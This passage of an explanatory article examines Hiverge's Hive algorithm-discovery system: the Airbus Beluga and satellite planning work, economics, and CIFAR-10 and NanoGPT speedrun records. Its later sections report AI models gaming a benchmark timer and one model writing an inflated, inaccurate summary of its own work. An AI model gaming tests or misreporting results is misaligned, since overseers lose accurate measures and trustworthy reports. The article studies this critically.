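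Finally, a prompt can include a summary of earlier attempts so that the model does not keep proposing the same thing. Finger and colleagues mention this as an option for such systems. The system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) stores a summary and ideas for improvement with each program.

The following table separates what Hiverge and Quantinuum have published about the Hive from details known only from similar systems.

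| Part of the search | Published about the Hive | Known only from similar systems |
|---|---|---|
| Code | It can change codebases with many files and folders | AlphaEvolve's recommended limit of 50 files |
| Models | Five families of models, with no extra training | How a search divides its requests between models |
| Selection | The fittest programs go on to the next generation | The odds of choosing each program |
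| Variety | Several models work on the same codebase | Islands, grids and the copying of programs between islands |
| Testing | Parallel sandboxes, with graphics processors if needed | Time limits and penalty scores |

Most of the missing details concern how the search chooses which programs to keep and alter. Google also gave few details about this at first. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that the AlphaEvolve paper named islands and MAP-Elites as inspirations but did not explain how the system used them. Hiverge's founders used islands in FunSearch, so I expect the Hive to have something similar.

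### Compared with exact solvers and neural networks

A company with a packing problem could also use an exact solver. It would describe the problem as a set of variables and constraints, and the solver would rule out whole groups of answers until it could prove that one was the best. Given the full list of items in advance, the solver would match the better rule on both days, using two bins for 4, 4, 6 and 6 and one bin for 4 and 4. When items arrive one at a time, the company has no full list to give it.

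In the talk, Fawzi called solvers mathematically sound and easy to deploy, but said they do not scale to problems with millions of variables and constraints. This is true of many problems, but solvers can handle some that large, because difficulty also depends on a problem's structure. A solver that stops early can usually also give a limit on how far its answer might be from the best one, which a heuristic from the Hive does not provide. If a solver can finish in the time available, a company has little reason to pay for a search. The Hive's programs can also use solvers, since they can call existing software libraries.

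A neural network could instead learn to pack bins from many examples, but its method would consist of thousands or millions of numbers that nobody can read as a set of rules. Romera-Paredes and colleagues argued that ordinary code is easier to deploy, because neural networks typically need specialised hardware and are notoriously hard to verify against a specification. The hardware argument is weaker for small networks, which run well on ordinary processors. But the gap rule above is certainly easier to check than a network that behaves the same way.

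Readable code can still take a long time to understand. An engineer can grasp the gap rule at a glance but would need days to study a 1,600-line planner. The engineer can still test the planner one part at a time, as the chemistry researchers did when they added the main parts of their algorithms one by one to measure what each contributed.

### Compared with coding agents

A coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, is a language model with tools to read files, edit code and run tests. It can keep working until it finishes a task. In autumn 2025, Fawzi said that finding fundamental algorithms was something "current coding agents are not good at". In December 2026, Dina said that a coding agent "executes a task it is given", while the Hive looks for new approaches.

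Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* makes a similar distinction, saying that AlphaEvolve is not a general coding assistant and cannot turn a plain description into a working program. It recommends that customers first use an ordinary coding agent to fix any faults in the starting program and the evaluator, then let AlphaEvolve improve the program.

But agents can now run the search as well. Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve* explains how a developer can ask a coding assistant to find a better algorithm for, say, a scheduling function. The assistant helps set up the search, runs the evaluation loop and helps add the best result to the company's code.

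Researchers have also used agents in the cycle instead of a single request to a language model. In *Effective Harness Engineering*, a coding agent improves each program and can consult the store of earlier ones while it works. A second agent rejects programs that cheat the evaluator.

*AgenticEvolve* (2026), from October, gives agents more freedom. The agent on each island has one file for the program that the evaluator will score and another that serves as a workspace, where it can look for new approaches by writing and running its own experiments. In the packing example, it could use the workspace to count how often a 2 kg gap stayed empty before it changed the rule. When the agent submits a new version, it receives the score and the best programs on its island, and occasionally top programs from neighbouring islands.

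Companies can try this without a specialised commercial product. Anyone can install rllm-org's *hive-evolve*, a platform that works with 42 different coding agents and is unrelated to Hiverge. The agents change a program, test it and submit the result, and they claim ideas to avoid duplicating work. The platform's instructions show that ordinary agents can run such a search, but not how good their algorithms are.

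The claim that coding agents only carry out assigned tasks is therefore out of date. It also doesn't distinguish them well from the Hive, which Quantinuum describes as a collective of language model agents, because the Hive is assigned tasks too. The customer chooses the goal, the data and usually the part of the code to change. A coding agent given the same evaluator and told to keep improving the score does much the same job.

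Hiverge may still organise the search better by choosing which programs to keep, mixing models and running many tests at once. A fair test would give the Hive and a team of coding agents the same starting program, evaluator and budget, and compare their best algorithms on held-out cases. Finger and colleagues instead compared the Hive's algorithms with methods that people had designed. A prospective customer could run the test against coding agents on its own problem before signing a contract.

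## Why would a company want its own algorithm, and what did Airbus get?

In a statement that Dina quotes, Alhussein Fawzi said that better general-purpose algorithms are worth less than "algorithms tailored to the specific challenges of individual companies". Hiverge's business depends on this claim, which is also the commercial case for his older idea of a new algorithm for each use.

The claim is doubtful for the economy as a whole, because a general algorithm may save each user less but can have far more users. Suppose a tailored algorithm saves one company 5% of a $2 million annual bill, or $100,000. A general algorithm that saved similar companies only 0.1% each, or $2,000 a year, would save more in total once more than 50 of them used it.

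Fawzi's claim is more convincing as a description of what Hiverge can sell. Once Strassen had published his method for multiplying matrices, anyone could use it without paying him. A tailored algorithm is useful mainly to one company, which has a reason to pay for it and keep it private.

Control of intellectual property matters to customers because a competitor could learn a lot from the code, data and evaluator they give to the Hive. Hiverge assures customers that they keep control, but this leaves some details for the contract, such as which outside language models receive the code and whether Hiverge may reuse a trick it found for one customer when it works for a rival. Ownership of the result could also be complicated because US copyright law protects only works with a human author. A company may therefore have to protect an evolved program mainly by keeping it secret.

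### The no-free-lunch theorem

A theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997 seems to support tailoring. It concerns search algorithms that know nothing about a problem except the scores of the answers they have tried. Averaged over every possible way of giving scores to answers, any two of these algorithms do equally well, provided that neither tries the same answer twice. For algorithms *A* and *B*,

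Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *A*) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *B*)

where *f* is one way of giving each answer a score, *d* is the list of scores an algorithm has seen after *m* tries, and the sum runs over every possible *f*.

For example, suppose there are three possible answers and each scores either 0 or 1. There are 2³ = 8 ways to assign the scores. An algorithm that tries the answers from left to right finds a 1 on its first try in four of the eight cases, and in six of the eight cases within two tries. An algorithm that goes from right to left gets the same results, and so does one that uses the first score to decide what to try next.

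An algorithm that does better than average on one company's problems must therefore do worse than average on some others. This rules out a search method that is best for everything, but it only weakly supports Fawzi's claim, because the average includes a vast number of problems that no company has. In most of those, the scores are random noise, so finding a good answer doesn't help find a better one. Real problems are more orderly. Swapping two neighbouring stops on a delivery route usually changes its length only slightly, so a general algorithm that makes small changes to good routes can work well for every delivery company.

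The theorem also doesn't cover algorithms that use more information than the scores. Strassen's method, for example, beats the standard one on all sufficiently large matrices, regardless of which company uses it. Where tailoring does help, the theorem doesn't show whether the gain is 50% or 0.01%, so a company has to measure it on its own problems.

### How many past cases are enough?

An algorithm that improves results on last year's orders is useful only if the improvement carries over to next year's. In 2016, Rishi Gupta and Tim Roughgarden developed a theory of when this happens, in the field now called data-driven algorithm design. They treated a company's problems as random draws from a distribution and asked how many samples are needed for an algorithm's average score on them to be close to its average over the whole distribution.

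The simplest version of the theory compares *N* algorithms, chosen before anyone looks at the data, with scores between 0 and 1. Suppose the company wants every algorithm's sample average to be within *ε* of its true average, and accepts a probability *δ* that at least one is further away. A sufficient number of independent cases is

*m* = ln(2*N*/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

This table gives the number of cases when *δ* is 5%:

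| Algorithms compared | Within 0.05 | Within 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 738 | 18,445 |
| 100,000 | 3,041 | 76,010 |

Comparing 100,000 algorithms takes only about four times as many cases as evaluating one, but measuring performance five times as precisely takes 25 times as many. A company hoping for a 2% improvement may therefore need a lot of data to be sure the improvement is real.

The second row is too optimistic for the Hive, because an evolutionary search writes new programs in response to earlier scores. To be safe, *N* has to count every program the search might have written. If a program has 1,600 lines of 40 characters, at eight bits per character, there are 2⁵¹²⁰⁰⁰ possible programs, and the formula gives about 71 million cases. The number actually needed is probably far lower, but it can't be calculated from this formula.

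Testing the winner on held-out cases solves most of this problem. Once the search has finished, the winner is a single fixed program, so the first row of the table applies, however long the program is. The company needs 738 held-out cases to estimate the program's average score to within 0.05.

Simple rules need less data than long programs. Gupta and Roughgarden studied rules that choose items for a knapsack in order of value/size^*ρ*, where *ρ* is a number to tune. With *ρ* = 0 the rule takes the most valuable items first, and with *ρ* = 1 it takes those with the most value for their size. The number of cases needed to tune *ρ* grows only with the logarithm of the number of items.

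All these results assume that future problems come from the same distribution as the old ones. If a delivery company wins a big new customer on the other side of the city, even 71 million old cases may not help much.

### When does a search pay for itself?

Let *C* be the yearly cost that the algorithm affects, *s* the fraction it saves, and *K* the full cost of the search, including the engineers' time. If the gain lasts *T* years before the problem changes, the company's profit is

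*C* × *s* × *T* − *K*

and it breaks even when *T* = *K*/(*C* × *s*). In this table, all the figures are invented and the search costs $100,000:

| Yearly cost | Fraction saved | Yearly saving | Time to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 5% | $25,000 | 4 years |
| $2 million | 5% | $100,000 | 1 year |
| $20 million | 5% | $1 million | about 5 weeks |
| $20 million | 0.7% | $140,000 | about 9 months |

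If the company with the $2 million bill has a problem that changes every six months, each search saves it $50,000, which is less than the search costs. Later searches should be cheaper, though, because the evaluator already exists. If each repeat costs $30,000, the company loses $50,000 in the first six months and gains $20,000 in every six months after that, so it is ahead by the end of the second year. Quested reported that Hiverge wants to provide algorithms that "continually adapt to changing environments", so the price of repeat searches is important.

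The company should also compare the saving with what its best alternative would save. Suppose its engineers could save 4% of the $2 million with a free solver and $10,000 worth of work. The Hive's 5% would then save only $20,000 a year more, and its extra $90,000 cost would take four and a half years to recover.

By this calculation, the best customers are large companies with stable problems. Airbus, the better known of Hiverge's two named customers, is clearly one of them. A small business needs either a cheap search or a much bigger percentage gain to justify the cost.

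### The Beluga loading puzzle

Airbus makes wings and other large parts at different sites and flies them between plants in the Beluga XL, a cargo aircraft. The parts travel on frames called jigs. *Interactive Exploration of Plan Spaces* (Gnad, Hecher and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules for handling jigs on the ground. They come off the aircraft in a fixed order, and trailers take them to storage racks. Each rack holds a row of jigs, and workers can reach only the two at the ends. Full jigs normally go in at the end nearer the aircraft and come out at the end nearer the factory. After workers remove the part, the empty jig goes back through the racks in the opposite direction and leaves on a later flight.

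The hard part is getting the jigs out in the right order. If wing A arrives before wing B and both go in the same rack, A blocks B when the factory needs B first. Putting an empty jig in a rack behind a full one traps both, because the full jig can't reach the factory and the empty one can't reach the aircraft.

Workers then have to swap jigs, moving one to another rack to free the one behind it. A swap takes 30 minutes, according to Eifler, Beriachvili and colleagues (2025) in *An Operator-Centric Trustable Decision-Making Tool for Planning Ground Logistic Operations*. As the racks fill up, swaps become more likely, and the whole system can jam. A jam that stopped production could cost Airbus millions of euros in delay penalties. Experienced engineers made the plans by hand, and could take up to two hours to replan when the schedule changed. The planning problem is also hard for computers,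 even with fewer than 10 jigs and five racks.

Airbus turned the puzzle into a competition with TUPLES, an EU-funded research project on trustworthy planning software. TUPLES's *The Airbus Beluga Competition is open!* (2024) invited entries in three tracks:

- **Deterministic scalability:** planning for large puzzles in which everything happens as expected.
- **Probabilistic scalability:** planning when random events can interfere.
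- **Explainability:** helping engineers understand a plan, for example by answering why a jig is on one rack rather than another, or how to avoid a swap.

Teams submitted their programs between 20 January and 30 March 2025. The prize budget was €5,000, according to TUPLES's *The Beluga™ Airbus Competition Challenge* (2025), and the winners could also work with the project's researchers for its last six months.

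Hiverge won both scalability tracks. *Recognizing Excellence in the Beluga™ AI Challenge* (2026), an article on a European research platform, names Bernardino Romera-Paredes and his colleague Kerry He as the winners. A team from Linköping University in Sweden won the explainability track. WASP, a Swedish AI research programme, introduced that team as the winners of the Beluga AI Challenge but then specified the track, so its account is consistent with Hiverge's wins.

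Neither announcement gives scores or the number of entrants, so it is hard to judge how strong the competition was. But WASP names four more Linköping researchers who took part in the challenge outside the explainability track, so the university presumably entered at least one of the tracks that Hiverge won. Its team had expertise in AI planning.

In the Mindstone talk, Fawzi said the Hive's planner grew from an empty function to 1,600 lines. The programs from the first few hours used greedy rules, such as finding the jigs in the way and dealing with them. By the end they used metaheuristics, general strategies for guiding a search, such as accepting a worse plan for a while to escape a dead end. He said the final planner could "solve the problem perfectly" and showed scenarios where it found a plan and the starting version did not. He seems to have meant that it always found a valid plan,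 which is easier than finding the shortest one.

Research from outside Hiverge also suggests that this approach suits planning. In *GenePlan*, Murray, Dervovic and colleagues (2026) used language models to evolve Python planners, each for one type of puzzle. The planners averaged 0.91 across eight types. On the usual scale for planning competitions, a planner would score 0.91 if it solved every puzzle with plans 10% longer than the best known ones.

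### What was 10,000 times faster?

Kahn reported that Hiverge's solution was 10,000 times faster than "the existing aircraft-loading algorithm". He did not name that algorithm, and Airbus's engineers were still replanning by hand. A day later, Quested wrote that the Hive's algorithms ran "several orders of magnitude faster than existing classical planners". A classical planner is a general program that takes a description of any such puzzle and searches for a sequence of actions that solves it. The baseline was therefore probably one or more classical planners, but neither Kahn nor Quested named them or gave running times.

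The choice of planner could make a large difference. Gnad and colleagues ran a planner that guarantees the shortest plan on 48 solvable puzzles from the explainability track. It solved 31 of them within the limit of 30 minutes per puzzle. A heuristic that found a reasonable plan in 0.18 seconds would be 10,000 times faster than a planner that needed the full half hour, but its task would be easier because it would not have to prove that no shorter plan existed.

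A fairer baseline would be another program written for this puzzle, such as the Subgoal Sampling Beluga Planner from TUPLES. It repeatedly picks a useful next step, such as getting a particular jig onto a trailer, and tries actions likely to achieve it. Eifler and colleagues call it efficient, although it can miss solutions. Comparing the Hive's planner with this one would show how much the Hive added to what specialists could already do by hand.

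Outsiders could run part of such a test. For instance, *Dynamic Tree Databases in Automated Planning* (2025), a study of computer memory in planning, uses 269 tasks from the challenge as a benchmark. To check the 10,000-fold figure, outsiders would also need Hiverge's planner and the name of the planner it beat.

Fawzi said the measure Airbus cared about was the number of times workers had to move parts, so speed may not have been what it needed most. A plan with one fewer swap saves half an hour, while nobody in the hangar would notice a 10,000-fold speedup in computing, from ten seconds to a thousandth of a second. A very fast planner is still useful for testing a plan against thousands of possible delays.

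It isn't clear whether Airbus has used the Hive's planner. In May 2025, planning engineers at its Hamburg plant tried a tool from TUPLES that combined the Subgoal Sampling Beluga Planner with several other methods. They liked being able to question and overrule the tool's advice. Eifler and colleagues do not list Hiverge's planner among the methods, but the competition had ended only weeks earlier. Hiverge may have contributed later, since the winners' collaboration could run until October. However, the organisers' article of May 2026 does not mention any use of its planner at an Airbus plant.

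### Choosing what a satellite photographs

Hiverge's other project with Airbus, planning satellite images, is commercial work. According to Dina, the plans also had to minimize costly satellite movements.

A modern observation satellite can turn to photograph places beside, ahead of or behind its path, but each turn takes time. Antuori, Wojtowicz and Hebrard, in *Solving the Agile Earth Observation Satellite Scheduling Problem*, express the main constraint as follows. If a satellite photographs target *a* and then target *b*,

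start of *b* ≥ start of *a* + time to photograph *a* + time to turn from *a* to *b*

The satellite must also take each photograph while its target is in view. The planner chooses the set of photographs with the highest total value that meets these constraints and fits in the onboard memory until the satellite can send the images to the ground.

Suppose a satellite has 60 seconds to take photographs, and each photograph takes 10. Target A is worth 5, and targets B and C are worth 4 each. The satellite needs 25 seconds to turn to A, but only 10 to turn to B and another 10 to turn from B to C. Turning between A and either B or C takes 40 seconds.

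A greedy planner that always takes the most valuable target goes to A first. It finishes after 35 seconds and has no time to reach another target, so it earns 5. Photographing B and then C takes 40 seconds and earns 8.

A planner could instead divide each target's value by the time needed to turn to it and photograph it. A scores 5/35, or 0.14, and B scores 4/20, or 0.20, so this planner picks B and then C. But if nobody has ordered C, it still picks B first, has no time left for A, and earns 4 instead of 5. The better rule depends on which orders usually come in, as in the bin packing example.

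Operators already use methods of very different quality. Antuori and colleagues mention that the scheduler for COSMO-SkyMed, a constellation of four satellites, takes as many images as it can in order of priority. They designed a more elaborate method for Prométhée, a company preparing to launch 20 satellites. Their method builds a plan with a greedy rule, calls an exact solver when that rule can't fit a photograph in, and then tries to improve the plan. It can handle up to 1,000 complex requests over six hours, and its results were slightly better than those of the leading existing methods. A new algorithm could beat a simple priority list by a wide margin and still be no better than the best published methods.

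Operators also need to set the value of each image carefully. A customer who orders a complete map of Scotland may have no use for half of it, but a planner that adds up the value of each image would give half the map half the full value. Antuori and colleagues suggest that operators start with low values for the pieces of a large order and raise them as the order nears completion.

Dina's article doesn't give a figure for the gain, such as the number of extra images or the reduction in turning, or name the method Airbus used before. Dina describes the approach as "already in use at the sharp end of industry", but doesn't say whether the new planner controls satellites in orbit or has only run in tests. The two companies are now working on more satellite problems, which suggests that Airbus was satisfied with the first result.

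## How much has the Hive sped up the training of neural networks?

The Hive has set records in two public contests for training neural networks quickly. It cut the best time by 24% in one, from 2.59 seconds to 1.98, and by 1.2% in the other. Hiverge has also claimed a threefold speed-up, which matches neither record. Outsiders can check both records and try to beat them because each has a named baseline and public code, unlike the 10,000-fold figure from the Airbus puzzle.

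### What a speedrun measures

A neural network learns by repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to fit a set of examples. In a speedrun, people compete to train a network to a fixed quality in the least time on fixed hardware. They publish their code, and the next person usually starts from the current record.

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 colour images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cats and trucks. The network learns from 50,000 of them and then classifies the other 10,000. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, set out the rules that later entrants followed. The clock starts when the program first accesses the training images and stops when it has labelled the test images. Average accuracy over repeated runs must be at least 94%, which was the target in an earlier Stanford contest and is about as accurate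 as a person. Each run uses one Nvidia A100 chip.

The same program gets a slightly different accuracy each time it runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.14 percentage points. Jordan calculated that confirming a gain of 0.02 points takes about 133 runs. That takes 11 hours of computing with an ordinary five-minute training program, but seven minutes with Jordan's 3.29-second program. A search like the Hive's has to score many candidates, so a contest this quick suits it well.

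Everyone in the contest measures accuracy on the same 10,000 images, so there are no held-out images to show whether a gain carries over to others.

### The CIFAR-10 record

These are the main steps in the record, starting with a program that David Page wrote in 2019:

| Program | Seconds on one A100 | Cut from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Page, 2019 | about 10.4 | |
| tysam-code, 2023 | 6.3 | 39% |
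| Jordan, 2024 | 3.29 | 48% |
| Jordan, with the Muon optimizer | 2.59 | 21% |
| Hiverge | 1.98 | 24% |

The 2.59-second time comes from Jordan's code repository, *cifar10-airbench*. Hiverge's cut in training time is about as large as the one before it and smaller than the two before that. It is a good result, since the easy gains had presumably already been made, but people had made similar improvements without the Hive.

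Hiverge's program keeps the main parts of the earlier ones: a "whitened" first layer, a small three-stage network, and a Muon-type optimizer. The Hive therefore improved a method people had designed rather than inventing a new one.

Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so their raw values mostly repeat each other. Whitening reduces this repetition by having the first layer recombine each 2×2 patch of pixels into numbers that are uncorrelated and vary by equal amounts. It was the most valuable single feature in Jordan's 2024 program, cutting training time from 18.3 seconds to 8.0 because the network needed only 21 passes through the images instead of 45.

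An optimizer is the rule for adjusting the weights. At each step, training produces a matrix *G* that gives the direction in which to change a matrix of weights. Usually a few directions in *G* are much stronger than the rest, and they dominate the change. Muon evens them out. Any matrix can be written as

*G* = *U* *S* *V*ᵀ

where *U* and *V* contain directions and *S* contains their strengths. Muon replaces *G* with something close to *U* *V*ᵀ, which gives every direction about the same strength. Calculating *U* and *V* exactly would be slow, so Muon scales *G* down and then applies a formula five times that changes each strength *s* to

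3.4445*s* − 4.7750*s*³ + 2.0315*s*⁵

Applying the formula five times changes a direction's strength from 0.1 to 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71. A direction that starts at 1 ends at 0.70, so the tenfold difference between the two almost disappears. The formula uses only matrix multiplications, which the chip does very quickly.

### The threefold claim

Kahn reported in September 2025 that Hiverge had made an "already optimized" training algorithm three times faster. He did not name the algorithm. The CIFAR-10 record is 1.3 times faster than its predecessor, and the NanoGPT record described below is 1.01 times faster. A threefold gain on CIFAR-10 would have cut the training time to 0.86 seconds.

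Hiverge's time is about three times as fast as the 2023 record of 6.3 seconds, so the claim may rest on an older baseline. In that case, Jordan deserves most of the credit. The claim could equally refer to private work unrelated to speedruns.

In its own release in insideHPC, Hiverge claimed smaller improvements of "more than 15 percent" over human-engineered methods on well-established benchmarks. The CIFAR-10 record supports a claim of that size. The threefold figure deserves little weight until Hiverge names the algorithm and the baseline.

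### Record 32 on NanoGPT

In the NanoGPT speedrun, eight Nvidia H100 chips train a small language model with 124 million weights until it reaches a loss of 3.28 on text it has not trained on. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, or piece of text. At a loss of 3.28, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 27 tokens (*e*^3.28).

The contest began in May 2024 with a time of 45 minutes. According to the project's page, *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024), Hiverge set record 32 on 11 September 2025, cutting the time by 1.9 seconds, from 2.656 minutes to 2.625. Another contributor took 3.6 seconds off Hiverge's time four days later.

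One of the contest's leading contributors explained the Hive's changes in *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, with a rough estimate of what each was worth:

- **Less precise numbers (0.5 seconds).** The Hive stored more of the model's numbers in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which takes half the memory of the usual 32-bit one. It is coarse: near 3.28, the values it can represent are about 0.016 apart. The main weight matrices stayed in 32 bits because rounding them did more harm.
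- **A gate on skip connections (1 second).** A skip connection carries information from an early layer directly to a later one. The old program began by giving it the same weight as the main path. The Hive multiplied it by 1/(1 + *e*^−*x*), where the model learns *x*, and started this gate at 0.18, which corresponds to an *x* of about −1.5. The model learned worse at first but ended up better, because it had to make more use of its deeper layers.
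- **Batched optimizer steps (0.5 seconds).** The eight chips have to combine their results, apply Muon and share the new weights. The Hive made them do this for several matrices at once.

The gate changed how the model learns, while the other two changes made the same learning run faster. All three are sensible improvements that a good engineer could have found.

### How METR graded the AI contributions

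METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed the NanoGPT records in April 2026. By then, 36 contributors had set 77 records and made training 31 times faster. A METR researcher, with help from Claude Code, graded each contribution by how hard the idea would have been to think of:

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | New research that others adopted widely | The Muon optimizer (record 3) |
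| Deep | A novel idea, or an unexpected use of one from another field | Giving the model extra information about pairs of tokens (record 62) |
| Moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | Increasing the batch size in three phases (record 46) |
| Shallow | Tuning a setting or using a new library | Upgrading to PyTorch 2.5.0 (record 7) |

The researcher also recorded whether contributors had invented the idea, adapted it or imported it directly from a paper or library.

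Hiverge's record was the first of four that credited an AI system. The later three credited Intology's Locus, Aster Lab's Aster and Dualverse AI's Station. METR judged all four to be real improvements, but rated them shallow to moderate and found that they adapted or imported existing ideas rather than inventing new ones. Station also discovered that the compiled program was ignoring one of its settings, which people had missed for months.

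Most of the speedup came from shallow and moderate ideas, which together made training about 21 times faster. Deep ideas and breakthroughs contributed a further factor of only about 1.5. METR also found that the four AI records looked much like recent human ones, and cautioned against treating them as strong evidence that AI has fewer deep ideas.

It is also hard to know how much of each record to credit to the AI. All four also list a human contributor, and METR did not know how closely people had directed the systems, how many attempts had failed or how much computing the systems had used. *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a similar problem in OpenAI's own training contest, where coding agents made it easier to take part but complicated the review, attribution and scoring of entries.

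In a later study, METR (2026) calculated that people needed roughly 16 hours to make the program 1% faster, which is about $2,500 at $150 an hour. It based this on interviews with two prolific contributors and an AI's estimates of the work behind each record. The cost stayed surprisingly steady as the record fell from three minutes to one and a half, a range that includes record 32. At that rate, Hiverge's 1.2% gain would have taken a skilled person about 19 hours, or nearly $3,000 of work. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR thinks it is probably too low because it leaves out much of the time people spent thinking and reading.

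### Do these gains carry over to larger models?

Hardly anyone needs to train a CIFAR-10 network half a second faster, so the results matter to Hiverge's customers only if the same methods, or the same kind of search, work on bigger models.

Some speedrun ideas have also worked in larger models. Muon began in the NanoGPT contest, and the developers of two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later used it. In a test described in *Modded-NanoGPT*, the October 2024 version of the program trained a model with 1.5 billion weights to about the level of the original GPT-2 for $233, compared with $576 for the starting program. Some of the contest's tricks are unlikely to work at larger scale, according to the same page.

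Two of the Hive's NanoGPT changes, batching the optimizer steps and using bfloat16, are general engineering techniques. The gate's starting value of 0.18 is more likely to need retuning for each model. Google's AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which is a smaller percentage than Hiverge's on either contest but better evidence that this kind of search can help a large developer.

### General models against Hiverge's code

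In July 2026, the research group Fulcrum tested whether general AI models could beat Hiverge's CIFAR-10 record. It ran Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 five times each, with a budget of 100 million tokens per run. The models started from Hiverge's program and could write and run code, but had no internet access.

Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 could not improve it. Fulcrum then let them start from Jordan's 2.59-second program instead, and they recorded gains of about 23%. Most of this came from training for less time. Fulcrum had lengthened the schedule to 10.5 passes through the images so that the starting program would reliably reach 94%. The models cut this to between 9 and 9.75 passes in every run, so part of the gain came from removing slack that Fulcrum had added.

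Fable 5's best program trained the network in 1.828 seconds, 7.6% less than the 1.978 seconds Fulcrum measured for Hiverge's. The main idea was to start with smaller images. The network trained first on images of 24×24 pixels, then 28×28, and finally the full 32×32. A 24×24 image has 576 pixels instead of 1,024, so the layers that scan the image do only a little over half as much work in each early step. The network learns less from small images and needs a slightly longer schedule, but training still takes less time overall.

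Other researchers had long used this technique, called progressive resizing, in contests with larger images. But nobody had used it in the public CIFAR-10 records, and the Hive hadn't used it either. Four of Fable's five runs found some version of it. Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 considered the idea but never tried it. In one run, Opus listed it as a possible improvement, then wrongly recalled that the existing programs already did something similar.

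Fulcrum found that Fable had memorised Hiverge's whole program, while Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 had memorised Jordan's. Fulcrum therefore gave the models the best program at the start. A model that began with a basic network could have reproduced the record from memory and appeared to have discovered it.

### How much of Fable's gain was real?

All three models engaged in specification gaming, raising the score in ways that did not serve its purpose. Fable did so most often and most inventively. During the runs, the test software recorded a 22.0% improvement over Hiverge's program. Fulcrum then removed the gaming from Fable's best program, ran it 200 times with a stricter timer and measured a 7.6% improvement. Because the timers differed, gaming may not explain the whole gap between the two figures.

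Most of the gaming changed what the clock measured. Fable moved some of the preparation of the images to before the clock started, although Hiverge's program did that work on the clock. It also submitted the same program again and again in the hope of landing on a faster machine. Fulcrum's timings for the best program show how much these two tricks would have added:

| What the timing allows | Seconds | Apparent cut from Hiverge's 1.978 |
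|---|---|---|
| Neither trick | 1.828 | 7.6% |
| Preparation off the clock | 1.766 | 10.7% |
| The same, on faster machines only | 1.726 | 12.7% |

The original version of that program also waited 60 seconds before the clock started, so that the chip could cool and run slightly faster. This saved about nine thousandths of a second. In a different run, Fable switched to two chips in a single-chip contest.

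Fable seems to have distinguished some of this from real progress. It called changes to the algorithm "genuine", but not the cooling pause or the hunt for fast machines. But it presented the preparation trick as a proper improvement. The gaming often began after Fable had run out of good ideas, declared its work finished, and received an automatic message to keep improving the score.

Its reports were unreliable too. One run never found progressive resizing and achieved almost no real speed-up. Its final summary described a reduction from a 12-second baseline to 1.88 seconds and credited the run with features that were already in Hiverge's program. The 12-second baseline appears nowhere else in the record of the run.

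### AI that improves AI

Fulcrum ran the experiment to learn about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better AI system, which then builds an even better one. Fulcrum concluded that current models can do the technical and experimental work needed to advance a small, well-defined piece of AI research. But it expects them to struggle to run a very large project alone, such as training a leading language model from start to finish.

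Fulcrum's main reason is the gaming. Somebody has to design a test that rewards only real progress, and this becomes much harder as the project grows. Even a two-second training run left room for several tricks, and people had to find them and regrade the result. Fulcrum suspects that models learn to game tests when developers train them on tasks with automatic scores, but does not know how hard it would be to remove this behavior.

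The argument is persuasive about models working without supervision. It is less persuasive about the limits of AI-assisted research, because a laboratory can employ people to check the results, as Fulcrum did. A 7.6% gain is useful even if it was overstated as 22%.

Results on NanoGPT also suggest that people still have to sort good changes from bad ones. METR had several models start from record 78 and gave each up to $10,000 for computing and model use. After re-running the winning programs many times, it credited Opus 4.8 with a gain of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 with about 1%. The apparent progress of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, turned out to be noise.

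The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and would have accepted about 70% of their ideas. The acceptable ideas accounted for about 60% of Opus's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's, or gains of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but called the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs". One rejected change was tailored to the contest's target loss, because it stopped updating part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of that target.

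In May 2026, three Yale students brought the record down to 81.2 seconds, about half of Hiverge's 157.5 seconds. One of them describes the work in *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026). They took ideas from papers and from conversations with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and dozens of their experiments failed. The one that worked added 36 adjustable numbers to the network, which let them train for 30 fewer steps.

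In June, an automated research system from the company Recursive cut the time from 79.7 seconds to 77.5, according to BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results*. That 2.8% gain is more than twice Hiverge's, and it came on a program that was already almost twice as fast as the one Hiverge had submitted.

The NanoGPT contest also has a track in which entrants may change only the optimizer and related settings. It is scored by the number of training steps, so a faster or cooler machine gives no advantage. In May 2026, agents using Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 beat the human record of 2,990 steps, and Opus reached 2,930. The experiment took about 10,000 training runs. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the agents were good at tuning and combining known methods but relied on human entrants for new ideas. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new,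 the agents could not improve on the baseline.

Three months later, the company tested 18 models in 153 runs, this time without internet access. The starting program took 3,290 steps and the best human entry took 2,600. In a run that lasted almost nine days, Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap between the starting program and the best human entry. Opus 5 came second with 2,920.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* attributes the differences between models mainly to how carefully they experimented, because nearly all of them found similar ideas. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run or after their own bug made it fail. Stronger models repeated tests with borderline results and retried failed ideas after the rest of the program had changed. Fable tried pairs of changes that made training worse individually but improved it together.

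The company's monitor found no cheating in these runs. Earlier models had exploited looser tests, and by then the company had built a stricter one. Each claimed record had to pass eight training runs with fixed random seeds and a checking program that the agents could not alter. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method.

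## What did the Hive find for quantum computers?

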